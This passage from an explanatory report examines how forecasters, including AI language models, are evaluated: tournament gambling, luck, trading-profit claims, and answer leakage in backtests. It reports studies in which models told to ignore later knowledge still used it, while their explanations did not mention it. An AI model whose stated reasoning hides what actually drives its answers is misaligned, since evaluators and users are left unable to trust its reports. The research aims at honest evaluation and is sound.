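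Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, measured how much gambling helps when questions are independent. In one set of simulations, a perfect forecaster knew the true distribution behind each of five numerical questions and competed with 30 less accurate players. Honest answers put her in the top three 13.5% of the time, not far above the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting one answer raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. A winner's curse probably makes both gains look slightly too large, because Sempere and Lawsen tried many distortions and reported the best, and each estimate came from 5,000 simulated contests with a standard error of about half a percentage point.

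In simulated contests with ten yes-or-no questions, the players most likely to reach the top five were skilled forecasters who randomly changed their answer to 0% or 100% on the question closest to 50%. Even unskilled forecasters reached the top five more often than skilled forecasters who answered honestly. Adding questions reduces the advantage of distorting an answer, but only if the new questions are independent.

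Some contests reward exaggeration even without a prize for first place. Good Judgment Open is the public platform from which Good Judgment recruits superforecasters. When Sempere and Lawsen examined it, the platform gave a question that resolved early as much weight as one that ran its full term. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks and otherwise cannot happen for the rest of the year. Under that rule, the best opening forecast was 74%. Good Judgment told them it knew of the problem and that the platform its superforecasters use had a proper scoring rule. Sempere and Lawsen guessed that the overall effect was small, but selecting people by such a score partly favors those who have learned to start high.

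### How often the most accurate forecaster wins

The wrong person can also win a contest in which everyone is honest. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) simulated tournaments with 300 contestants and 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant missed the true probability by a fixed amount, randomly too high or too low. The amount ranged from almost nothing for the best contestant to 30 percentage points for the worst. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best contestants never won. Yet when two contestants' errors differed by 10 percentage points, the more accurate one scored better about 90% of the time.

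The best contestants all give nearly the same forecasts, so none of them can be much luckier than the others. Suppose there are 100 independent questions, each with a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 0.25. Someone who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.01, so they have roughly a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. With 100 such people in the contest, the luckiest would typically score about 0.235.

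The paradox weakens when even the best contestants make sizeable errors. When Aldous let the errors range from 15 to 45 points, more accurate contestants were more likely to win, though by less than one might expect. He also notes that his contestants' errors were independent, while real contestants read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction. Real contests therefore offer fewer independent chances to win by luck than his simulations did.

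Evidence from real tournaments also suggests that strong results reflect skill. Aldous quotes the Good Judgment Project's finding that superforecasters stayed accurate for two years after their selection instead of falling back towards the average. However, the project also put them on teams together, which may have raised their accuracy and hidden some of the fall.

### People who called an extreme event

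Many well-known forecasters owe their reputation to one unusual prediction. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), by Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, examines what we can infer about a forecaster from such a success, using two laboratory experiments and professional forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal. The published forecasts were quarterly and covered interest rates and inflation over three years, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*.

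In *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) told the Harvard Business Review that the analyst who had correctly predicted the most unusual outcomes, six of them, had the worst overall accuracy. His forecasts were off by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the other analysts. Another analyst, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to foresee a rise in inflation. He credited a visit to a Californian clothing company that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

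Fang's explanation, in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions, while those who weigh all the evidence rarely do. A simple model shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose an economic figure varies around its usual level with a standard deviation of 1, and forecasters see a signal equal to the coming figure plus noise of the same size. A careful forecaster predicts half the signal, since half its variance is noise. An overreacting one predicts the whole signal. If an extreme outcome is one more than 2 above the usual level, which happens about 2% of the time, their records are:

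| | Careful forecaster | Overreacting forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes correctly predicted | 6% | 64% |
| Extreme predictions that came true | 61% | 18% |
| Mean squared error (lower is better) | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The overreacting forecaster correctly predicts ten times as many extreme outcomes with the same information, so anyone who picks forecasters by their famous successes will mostly pick those who overreact.

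A post on the investment blog Daily Speculations objects that the study's result is built into its measure. According to the post, Denrell and Fang counted a prediction as extreme if it was more than 20% from the average forecast, and found a correlation of 0.53 between successful extreme predictions and average error. People who often predict extremes will miss by a lot in ordinary periods. This is close to Denrell and Fang's own explanation, so it does little to refute them. The post's complaint about the short period is stronger. All the analysts faced the same few surprises in interest rates and inflation between 2002 and 2005, so the newspaper data contain few independent outcomes.

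A successful extreme prediction can come from someone with poor judgment who got lucky or from someone with much better information. The better-informed person's extreme predictions would come true more often, so a reader needs all of a person's extreme predictions, including the forgotten ones, to tell the two apart.

### Trading profits as evidence of skill

Alexander wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) that the founder of an AI forecasting startup had told him its system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believed the claim.

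Profits have advantages over scores as evidence. Traders can't inflate their profits by picking easy questions, because a contract that is 99% likely to pay a dollar costs about 99 cents. The exchange decides the outcomes, so traders can't grade themselves generously. A profit also shows that the trader did better than the market price after fees, and that somebody was willing to trade at that price.

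Luck would be a poor explanation if only one trader had tried to turn $35 into $2 million, and had tried only once. If prices are fair, no betting strategy can change the expected value of $35. The chance of reaching $2 million is therefore at most 35 ÷ 2,000,000, or 1 in 57,000, and fees make it lower. This limit applies whether the trader stakes everything on each of sixteen even bets in a row or on each of three contracts in a row priced at about 2.6 cents.

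The chance that at least one entrant succeeds by luck grows with the number of entrants. If 300 AI startups had each tried this once, the chance that any of them would succeed by luck would be at most about 0.5%. If 57,000 traders had each gambled $35, it would be unsurprising for one to become a millionaire by luck. The count should also include the founder's other accounts and any earlier versions of the system that lost money. CBS News, in *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*, cites an analysis in which more than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the 2026 elections, and losing traders have less reason to talk about their results.

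The account statements would also have to show that nobody deposited more money along the way. Alexander's post elsewhere gives the startup's gain as 100,000-fold, but the dollar figures imply 57,000-fold, so at least one of the numbers is imprecise.

We need to know the bet sizes and the number of separate bets to judge what the profit implies about future forecasts. A trader who wins 55% of even bets and stakes 10% of their money each time, the share that makes it grow fastest in the long run, would typically need about 2,200 separate bets to make the same $2 million, or ten a day for seven months. That many bets would measure the 55% to within about one percentage point. Three winning longshots could produce the same profit but would be very little evidence of how often the trader is right.

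Even a large and repeatable profit may come from something other than forecasting. A program can react to published news faster than other traders, or exploit related contracts whose prices are inconsistent. A list of trades with their times would help distinguish these explanations. If the startup's figures are right and it made only a few attempts, it has probably found a real edge, but the profit alone doesn't show that its system would forecast next year's wars or elections well.

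Luck is a more plausible explanation for another result in Alexander's post. The AI forecasting company FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed not to depend on whether the market rises or falls. If this was over one year and such a portfolio's annual return has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about one unskilled firm in 20 would do as well by luck. The company also said it had beaten Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins, which would be useful separate evidence if it published the trades.

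Traders also choose their questions. FutureSearch describes a tool that leaves out Kalshi markets on sports and crypto, as well as those where insiders may know more, then highlights the remaining markets where its AI disagrees most with the price. This is a sensible way to look for trades, but profits from it would not show how accurate the AI is on questions customers pick.

Picking the largest disagreements between the AI and the market also creates a winner's curse, because these are often the AI's largest mistakes. Suppose the AI's and the market's errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10 and 5 points. When the AI's forecast and the market price are 20 points apart, the market is wrong by 4 points on average and the AI by 16. A trader could still profit from the 4 points, but would lose money by betting as if the whole gap were real.

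### Retests, shrinkage and other remedies

The most reliable remedy is to choose forecasters on one set of questions and score them on another. Alexander's contest provided a small test when five of the top 15 forecasters from 2022 entered again the next year. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports that these five averaged the 88th percentile among about 3,300 entrants. The top 15 had averaged about the 98th percentile. If skill and luck are normally distributed, the average fell from about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean to 1.2, so a little over half of the lead remained. Alexander concluded that most winners have skill around the 90th percentile and that the rest of their result is luck. Five volunteers are too few for a precise estimate, but they clearly did better than average entrants.

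The two sets of questions must not share a cause. If an organizer randomly splits questions about one election into two halves, a lucky gambler will look brilliant in both. Splitting questions by period is safer, and doing so matters just as much for teams, such as the team of top bots in Metaculus's FutureEval comparisons. Repeated testing removes gamblers slowly, since one in eight will still have a perfect record after three 50-50 elections. A test set also loses value with use, because an organizer who tries ten finalists on it and reports the best result reintroduces the winner's curse.

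When new questions are not available, a statistician can shrink each score towards the average of the field. The estimated lead is

measured lead × skill variance ÷ (skill variance + noise variance).

Skill variance measures how much forecasters truly differ. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured scores gives an estimate of it. Suppose true skill has a standard deviation of 0.02 and the score on a single question has a noise standard deviation of 0.2. One forecaster leads the field by 0.05 after 20 questions and another by 0.03 after 500. Shrinkage reduces the leads to 0.008 and 0.025, so the second forecaster is the better choice. The method uses all the data, but it needs a good estimate of the noise. Treating a gambler's 20 election questions as independent would shrink the gambler's score far too little. The method can also shrink an exceptional forecaster's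 score too much.

Other methods suit an organizer who wants to identify every forecaster who beats the crowd, instead of estimating how good the top one is. If 100 forecasters are only as good as the crowd, about five of them will pass a test at the 5% level. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by 100. A forecaster would then need a lead of about 3.3 standard errors to pass, and many who really are better than the crowd would fail.

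The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false discoveries among those who pass. For each forecaster, the organizer calculates a p-value, the chance of a lead at least that large without real skill, and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. To limit false discoveries to 10%, the organizer finds the last position k where the p-value is no more than 10% × k ÷ 100, and passes everyone up to that point. If the tenth p-value is 1%, for example, at least ten forecasters pass. The p-values must account for clusters of correlated outcomes, or one election could let a whole group of lucky forecasters pass.

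None of these corrections stops contestants from gambling in the first place. Sempere and Lawsen suggest replacing the prize for first place with a lottery in which better scores earn more tickets. To keep honesty optimal, a contestant's chance of winning has to rise in a straight line with a proper score. With n contestants, it can be

1/n + (contestant's score − average score of the others) ÷ n,

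where the score is 1 minus the Brier score. In the election contest with 99 honest rivals, the gambler's chance of winning falls from 50% to about 0.8%, while an honest entrant's is 1%. But a forecaster who somehow knew every answer would have a chance of only 1.25%, so the lottery gives people little reason to work hard.

Jens Witkowski and colleagues designed a contest that holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win. However, honest forecasting is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if learning the answer to one question would not change anyone's forecasts on the others, so the design would also fail on the 20 election questions. A lottery also cannot remove the reputation that comes with a high rank, so Sempere and Lawsen suggest keeping winners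 anonymous, which would be hard to reconcile with a public leaderboard.

Investors face the same selection problem when they try thousands of trading rules on past prices and keep the best. Besides testing over separate periods, Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting how much results vary as well as their average, as people in finance do. David Bailey and co-authors, whom they cite, proposed a way to estimate how often the choice of the best rule fails. To apply it to forecasters, an organizer could divide their records into, say, eight periods, which can be split into two halves of four in 70 ways if the order of the halves counts. For each split, the organizer finds the top forecaster in the first half and checks that person's rank in the second. If the top forecaster falls below the median in about half of the splits, choosing the winner was no better than choosing at random.

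This test needs the scores of every forecaster or system that was tried, including those that were dropped. Shrinkage and false-discovery methods need them too, because the field looks better than it was when the losers are missing. If nobody kept the discarded records, only a test on new questions can show how much of the winner's lead was luck.

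## Testing language models on past events without leaking the answers

The most reliable way to test a forecaster is on new questions, but the answers can take months to arrive, and by then the developer may have replaced the model. Many developers therefore run backtests, which use past events. They can score a thousand forecasts in an afternoon, change the system, and score it again the next morning.

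Testing a language model on past events only works if the model doesn't have the answers. The answers can leak through the choice of questions, the search tool or the model's training.

### Questions that give away their answers

Paleka and colleagues use a time traveler to explain how a question can leak its own answer. If a visitor from 2035 who can already grade the prediction asks whether people will find alien life before 2040, the answer must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. Backtests can leak answers in the same way, because developers use only questions they can already grade. For example, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" was a reasonable question in 2021. She died in 2022, but she would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows that the test takes place in 2025 can rule out yes without knowing anything about her health.

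The leak comes from using only questions that have already resolved. If a platform asks in 2024 whether various events will happen by 2030, a developer who collects the resolved questions in 2026 gets mostly those about events that have already happened. The alarmist from the earlier example of 100 possible shocks would score well on such a set.

Paleka and colleagues found such questions in published datasets. In one, from a 2024 paper by Danny Halawi and colleagues, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early, including one about whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. In another, by Tao and colleagues, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. If a model that would otherwise score 0.20 on these questions got them all right, its average Brier score would improve by about 0.008 on the first dataset and 0.02 on the second. Paleka and colleagues have no proof that any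 model exploited the pattern.

Questions that a developer generates from news reports after the event can reveal even more about the answers. Journalists rarely report that something predictably didn't happen, and details from their reports end up in the questions. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues is whether a body will be found inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Probably nobody would have thought to ask this in October. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the dataset consists of questions too specific to ask in advance, though they admit that this is subjective. They also found that even weak classifiers could answer more than 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly. Dai and colleagues had tried to balance the dataset by adding altered questions with the opposite answer, but the questions remained too specific.

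A backtest built from later news also contains too few questions about failed companies, because journalists soon stop writing about them. If a company shuts down early in 2025, a question generator is unlikely to produce a question about its revenue later that year. A forecaster in 2024 could easily have faced that question, and the correct answer would have been zero.

### Search results from after the forecast date

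Most forecasting systems search for news, and developers usually limit the search to pages dated before the forecast. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026), El Lahib, Xia and colleagues measured how well this works. They took 393 resolved Metaculus questions and collected about 100 pages for each, using Google's date filter set to the day the question opened. They did the same with DuckDuckGo. A language model then graded every page for information from after that day.

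| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with any later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017 but updated through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose list of related articles mentioned a launch in December 2023. For a question about NATO, a page marked as last updated in 2020 described Finland joining in 2023, so checking the dates printed on pages doesn't solve the problem either. A page can also reveal an answer by what it leaves out. A CNN timeline of US–Iran conflict from 1951 to 2025 listed no war before 2024, which was enough to answer a question about whether there would be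 one.

To measure the effect of leaks, El Lahib and colleagues had OpenAI's model gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025. Its Brier score was 0.244 with no pages, 0.242 with only clean pages and 0.108 with only pages that contained major leaks. The drop overstates the usual effect, because they chose questions for which at least one page revealed the answer and then removed all the clean pages. A system that reads ten pages instead of 100 would also find fewer leaks. If the same drop applied to 41% of questions and the rest were unaffected, the average would fall from 0.24 to about 0.19, which would still make a forecaster who is hardly better than a coin toss look useful.

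Search engines can leak information about later events even when every page they return is old. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic. A date filter can't prevent this, because Google ranks old pages with today's algorithm, and a forecaster can infer from the order of the results which facts later became important.

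### What the model remembers

A model without a search tool may still have learned the answer in training. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date a model's training data are said to end, but they do so to tell users when its answers become unreliable. The date may cover only the main stage of training, and data the developer later collected from users can add newer information.

OpenAI's GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023, but when Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date of Joe Biden's November 15 meeting with Xi Jinping. It may have guessed, since the press had discussed the visit in October. A clearer case is Anthropic's Claude app, whose standing instructions reportedly included the fact that Donald Trump had taken office in January 2025, two months after the model's stated cutoff.

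Developers who want to use older questions often tell the model to ignore everything it learned after a certain date. *The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) tested this by telling GPT-4o to ignore all information after 2010 and asking whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in each quarter. GPT-4o was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for later ones, so the instruction made no difference. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, its accuracy was 40%. That figure is imprecise because it covers only a handful of quarters, but no economist forecasts growth with close to 98% accuracy.

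Removing names and dates from the input does not reliably prevent leaks either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of a call between a company's managers and investors, with all names, numbers, places and dates removed. The model correctly identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. It also recognized every anonymized call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

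Models remember some data better than others. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found in *Total Recall?* that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recalled US unemployment and inflation fairly accurately back to the Second World War, but missed many of the short-term swings in economic growth. Its growth figures mixed the first published estimate with later revisions, even when the researchers asked for the first estimate. This is a subtle leak, because a forecaster at the time could have seen only the first estimate.

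Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of whether models can ignore later knowledge, in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They told nine models to answer forecasting questions using only what they knew before January 2023. About 200 of the questions had resolved before every model's training cutoff, and about 275 resolved after every cutoff. The models did much better on the first set, and the instruction closed only 48% of that gap. The second set was not much harder for people, since the Metaculus crowd's early forecasts scored 0.232 on the first set and 0.243 on the second.

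The remaining 52% probably overstates leakage. A model that obeyed perfectly would be forecasting up to 15 months ahead on the earlier questions and more than two years ahead on the later ones, so it should do worse on the later ones. Better evidence of leakage is that each model's scores worsened suddenly at its own cutoff. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 got worse by about 0.13 in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 0.17 around January 2025. If the questions had just become harder, both models should have got worse at the same time.

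Reading a model's explanations doesn't reveal leaked answers. For models trained to reason at length, 98.8% of explanations didn't mention later events, a slightly higher share than for the other models. Yet the reasoning models had a larger advantage on the earlier questions, at 0.097 compared with 0.067 for the others.

Better instructions help somewhat. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found both potential and limits in telling a model to forget, and *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) got better results with prompts based on recall than with direct or step-by-step ones. The gains were largest where the forbidden knowledge was only causally related to the question. But withholding a fact is easier for a model than giving the probability it would have given without knowing that fact. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that a lower score after such an instruction would not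 prove that the model had set its memory aside, because it might be imitating a worse forecaster.

Developers can test whether a model's memory affects its forecasts. In *Fake Date Tests* (2026), Eliseev and Seleznev gave three open-weight models the US interest rate, growth and inflation at 80 past dates and asked for forecasts one year ahead. They then repeated the test with the same numbers dated 2030. The models were told not to use outside knowledge from later than three years before the real date, so both versions should have produced the same spread of forecasts. All three models failed. Their forecasts for 2030 might differ for reasons other than memory, but when Eliseev and Seleznev allowed all knowledge up to August 2025 and varied only the future date, the forecasts changed much less. Passing such a test would not prove that a model's forecasts are unaffected by memory, since memory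 could affect both versions equally.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests a model's recall of whether a figure went up or down, then uses a regression to check whether the model's forecasts are more accurate where its recall is stronger.

### The human-level claims of 2024

Two papers from 2024 show how these leaks affected a public debate. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues built a system around GPT-4 that searched for news, summarized it and averaged several forecasts. They tested it on 914 questions from five forecasting platforms, all opened after the model's stated cutoff. The system's Brier score was 0.179, worse than the crowd's 0.149. When the crowd was unsure, with a forecast between 30% and 70%, the system did very slightly better than the crowd.

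This was careful work, and the early-resolving questions can explain only a small part of the result. The problem was mostly the title, since the system was 0.03 behind the crowd and Halawi and colleagues themselves considered a difference of 0.02 large.

In September of that year, Long Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made a much bolder claim in *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters*. Their simpler system used GPT-4o, a basic news search and two prompts. On 177 Metaculus questions, its accuracy was 87.7%, against 87.0% for the crowd. That difference is about one question, and the system was ahead only after the researchers adjusted its raw forecasts, which they didn't do for the crowd's.

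Halawi then ran their code on 324 questions that had opened after November 2023. The system scored 0.195 and the crowd 0.141. The cutoff was part of the explanation. Phan and colleagues had assumed that GPT-4o had no information from after October 2023, but it could report that Mike Johnson had become speaker of the US House of Representatives late that month, which was the answer to one of their questions. Critics also found later information in the search results, although Phan and colleagues had filtered out articles that obviously contained it.

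The claim failed in the retest, which used questions with less opportunity for leaks. The new questions may also have been harder, so the retest doesn't show how much of the original result came from leakage. Models have improved a great deal since then, and GPT-5 did as well as the market price in the evaluation by Yang and colleagues described earlier, but that doesn't make the 2024 backtest sound. Many researchers have since moved to live tests.

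### Why scores before and after the cutoff cannot measure leakage

Testers usually check a backtest for leakage by comparing the model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. They suspect leakage if the model does much better on the earlier questions. Zhang and Stadie's *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) shows that this check can miss real leakage and can also flag leakage where there is none.

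The difficulty is that a model legitimately has more information about some periods than others. If its training data ends in January 2025, the data will include the candidates and latest polls for an election in February, but will be almost a year old by an election in December. The model's scores will tend to get worse for events further from the cutoff, even if its training data contains none of the answers. Zhang and Stadie call this effect recency.

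Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models on ForecastBench questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's stated cutoff. They split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 after subtracting the crowd's Brier score. The usual check would have flagged all four for leakage, although none could have seen an answer in training if the stated cutoffs were correct. In support of that assumption, they report that the gaps shrank together when they compared all five models over the same period.

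A model can also score equally well before and after its cutoff even when answers have leaked. Suppose that without leaks it would score 0.22 on the questions before its cutoff and 0.18 on those after it, perhaps because the earlier questions were harder. If leaked answers improve the first score by 0.04, both scores will be 0.18 and comparing them won't reveal the leak.

Zhang and Stadie prove that adding more questions can't solve this. If a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions from before its training cutoff, its score without leakage could be anything from 0.10 to 1. The upper end is unrealistic, since anyone can score 0.25 by always saying 50%. But ruling it out requires an assumption about how well the model would have done without leakage, and that assumption can't be derived from the scores.

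### How much a partial leak is worth

A model doesn't need to remember an answer perfectly to benefit. Zhang and Stadie describe a leaked forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the outcome, with weight w on the outcome:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome.

The distance between the forecast and the outcome shrinks by a factor of 1 − w, so the Brier score shrinks by a factor of (1 − w)². If the honest Brier score is b, the improvement is

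b − (1 − w)²b = b × w(2 − w).

Take an event that happened and to which the model would honestly have given 40%, for a score of 0.36:

| Weight on the outcome (w) | Forecast | Brier score | Share of the full improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.360 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 58% | 0.176 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 0.090 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

With w = 0.3, the model's forecast is only 58%, which looks like ordinary uncertainty, but it gains half the accuracy it would gain from knowing the answer. An explanation or forecast can therefore appear free of leaked information even when much of its accuracy comes from a leak.

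The improvement also depends on b, the forecast the model would have made without the leak. If b is 95%, even a complete leak can improve the score by only 0.0025. Leakage therefore matters most for surprising events that the training data covered well, such as an upset in a major election. An average contamination rate doesn't reflect this because it weights leaked answers to easy and hard questions equally.

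The formula assumes that leaked information always moves the forecast towards the truth. To test it, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on text that included news-style documents about forecasting questions. The text was the same for both, except that only the first copy's documents gave the outcomes. With 64 documents per question, the leak improved the first copy's Brier score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted this pattern well, but overestimated the effect on the hardest questions.

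### Two ways to estimate the leak

Measuring leakage requires information from outside the backtest. Zhang and Stadie offer two methods, both borrowed from economics.

Regression discontinuity can test for leakage by checking whether a model's Brier score jumps at its training cutoff. A jump suggests leakage because memorized answers should stop abruptly at that date, while legitimate knowledge should fade gradually. The method requires an accurate cutoff date, enough questions close to it, and the assumption that nothing else changes suddenly there. It measures leakage only near the cutoff, so correcting the score for the whole backtest requires further assumptions.

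Difference-in-differences compares the model with a second one that can't have seen any of the answers. Suppose the first model scores 0.14 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones, while the second scores 0.17 and 0.21 on the same two sets. The first model's score is worse by 0.06 on the later questions, and the second's is worse by 0.04. The difference, 0.02, is the estimated effect of the leak, so the first model's corrected score on the earlier questions is 0.16.

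Without leakage, the tested model's performance would have to change between the two periods by the same amount as the clean model's, though the two models don't have to be equally good. A weak clean model may be far from meeting this condition. For example, one that always predicts 50% scores 0.25 in both periods, so the whole 0.06 would count as leakage. When Zhang and Stadie used the old GPT-3.5 Turbo for comparison, their leakage estimate for a Qwen model rose to 0.055, although a better-matched comparison with GPT-5 had found no significant leak.

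The two trained copies also provided a test of the first method. The copy with leaked answers showed a jump of 0.052 at the cutoff, and the clean copy showed one of 0.012. But the true improvement from the leak averaged only 0.024 per question. Most of the leaked outcomes were No, so the copy trained on them learned to favour No in general, which made it worse on later questions and enlarged the jump. A jump is therefore good evidence of a leak but can be a poor estimate of its size.

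### Results for leading models

Zhang and Stadie applied these methods to recent models:

| Comparison | Models tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jump at each model's own cutoff, measured against two other companies' models | DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi-K2.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 | No significant jump |
| Change between periods, measured against GPT-5 | Five models that looked suspicious on the usual check | No significant leakage |
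| Jump at the cutoff, measured against live forecasts by GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.5 | Jump of 0.078 |
| Jump at the cutoff on dated programming problems | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Jumps of 9.0 and 9.5 percentage points in problems solved |

Earlier research had already documented leaks in the programming problems, so they served as a check that the method works on real models. Each model showed a significant jump at its own cutoff and at none of the other dates tested.

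The negative results do not rule out leakage. Most of the tests could reliably detect only leaks of at least about 0.05 to 0.11, which is more than the gap between many rival forecasters. A model could therefore gain 0.03 from leaked answers and still pass. The Qwen model's developer also gave only the year of its cutoff, so the tests would have missed any leakage that was the same on both sides of the date tested.

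The jump for GPT-5.5 is the only sign of leakage in the forecasting tests. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.057 to 0.124, and the older OpenAI models used for comparison made their forecasts before the events, so those forecasts can't contain leaked answers. But only 60 of the questions had resolved before the cutoff. Comparing GPT-5.5 with other companies' models gave a jump of only 0.034, which was not significant, and dates with no cutoff produced jumps of up to 0.048. GPT-5.5 probably benefited from some leaked information near its cutoff, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

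### A protocol and its costs

A model can't have learned about events after its release, provided that the developer doesn't change its weights or add news to its instructions. Paleka and colleagues also consider a buffer of a few months after the stated training cutoff, which keeps more questions but relies on the developer's date being accurate. The release date is the safer bound for a published claim.

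Testing a model only on questions from after its release leaves far fewer questions. A model released a month ago has only a month of usable questions, and a fair comparison of several models has to start from the newest one's release. If the difference between two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, an average gap of 0.02 takes 400 independent questions to reach two standard errors. The restriction also limits how far ahead the model can be tested. Six months after release, a one-year forecast can be scored only if it starts before the release, and the model's training data may then include events from after the start date.

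Researchers can avoid the wait by training a new model only on text from before a chosen date. But Eliseev and Seleznev note that such models have been several orders of magnitude smaller than leading ones. These smaller models are useful for studying how models forecast, but they can't show how well a leading model would have done.

**The test should use only questions for which every possible answer could already be verified.** In July, "Will this happen by June 30?" qualifies, but "Will this happen by 2030?" does not, even if the event has already happened, because a "no" could not yet be verified. People should have written the questions before the events, and the developer should keep every question that meets the rule. This excludes most long-term questions, which are often the ones users care about most.

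The developer can build a **frozen archive** of pages saved before the events and let the model search only those dated before the forecast. Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Hindcast* with about 18 million Reddit posts and comments from January 2024 to January 2026, testing nine open-weight models on 216 Polymarket questions. Access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models, in the best case from 0.234 to 0.179. It made forecasts worse on entertainment questions, most of them about which song would top the charts, because the models mistook fans' excitement for evidence.

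The posts were from the right dates, but the way Ye and colleagues chose their questions probably made the archive look more useful than it is. To find questions for which Reddit contained strong evidence, they used a language model that knew the outcomes and scored how well the posts supported the correct answer. Questions on which Reddit was confidently wrong were therefore less likely to be included. They also selected nearly equal numbers of questions that resolved Yes and No from a pool in which 83% had resolved No. A forecaster who gave every question a 17% chance of Yes, the pool's base rate, would score 0.14 on the pool but 0.35 on the test.

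An archive also limits what the model can find. Reddit has plenty about sport and little about regional politics, so a poor score may reflect missing evidence. The way pages are ranked can also leak information. FutureSearch built a backtest from pages saved before the questions resolved but ranked them using live Google results, so later events could influence what the model read first. Paleka and colleagues suggest using simple word matching or an older search model, which avoids this leak but finds less relevant pages.

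*Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) uses the live web but has a language model block pages that contain later information. This gives the forecaster far more to read than a frozen archive does, but some leaks will get through. Blocking can also bias the results, because a blocked page may have pointed to the wrong answer before its owner updated it, and a forecaster at the time would have had to deal with that misleading evidence. A frozen archive is better for measuring accuracy, but a filter may be good enough for finding bugs during development.

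Testers should include a comparison model that had no access to the answers, ideally an earlier model from the same family whose forecasts were recorded before the events. They should choose it before seeing the results and give it the same questions. On questions whose answers neither model could have seen, the two models' scores should also rise and fall together over time. If the correction for leaked answers is large or depends heavily on which comparison model is used, the corrected score isn't reliable enough to publish as a measure of skill. The comparison model needs regular replacement because its knowledge goes out of date.

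**Recording training on past events.** Developers increasingly use resolved questions to train forecasters as well as to test them, which creates new leaks because each answer the model learns from can help it with related questions. If training includes "Who will win the election?" before "Who will win the primaries?", the model can get the second right by remembering the answer to the first. It is then rewarded for memory, which the developer may mistake for better judgment.

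Putting the questions in date order prevents that leak but creates another problem. By the time the model reaches questions about November, it has learned what happened in October, so it practices forecasting a few weeks ahead even if the question asks for a forecast as of January. Paleka and colleagues want a training method that penalizes memorizing events while still teaching the model to forecast, but they don't have one.

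Further training on resolved questions also moves a model's cutoff later. If the base model's documented cutoff is January but the developer trains it on questions that resolved up to August, a test on events from May is no longer clean. The developer should publish the latest outcome date in the training set and test only on later events. It should also report how many versions it tried on the backtest, so that readers can allow for the winner's curse.

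## Comparing AI forecasters with people and market prices on live questions

In a live test, forecasters answer before anyone knows the outcomes, so the answers can't leak from search results or training data. But an organizer still has to choose the questions, one event can decide many of them, and the people or market prices that AI systems compete against may be easier to beat than they sound. Most of the evidence that AI now forecasts as well as the best people comes from three live tests: ForecastBench, Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments and the Metaculus Cup.

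### Questions and scores on ForecastBench

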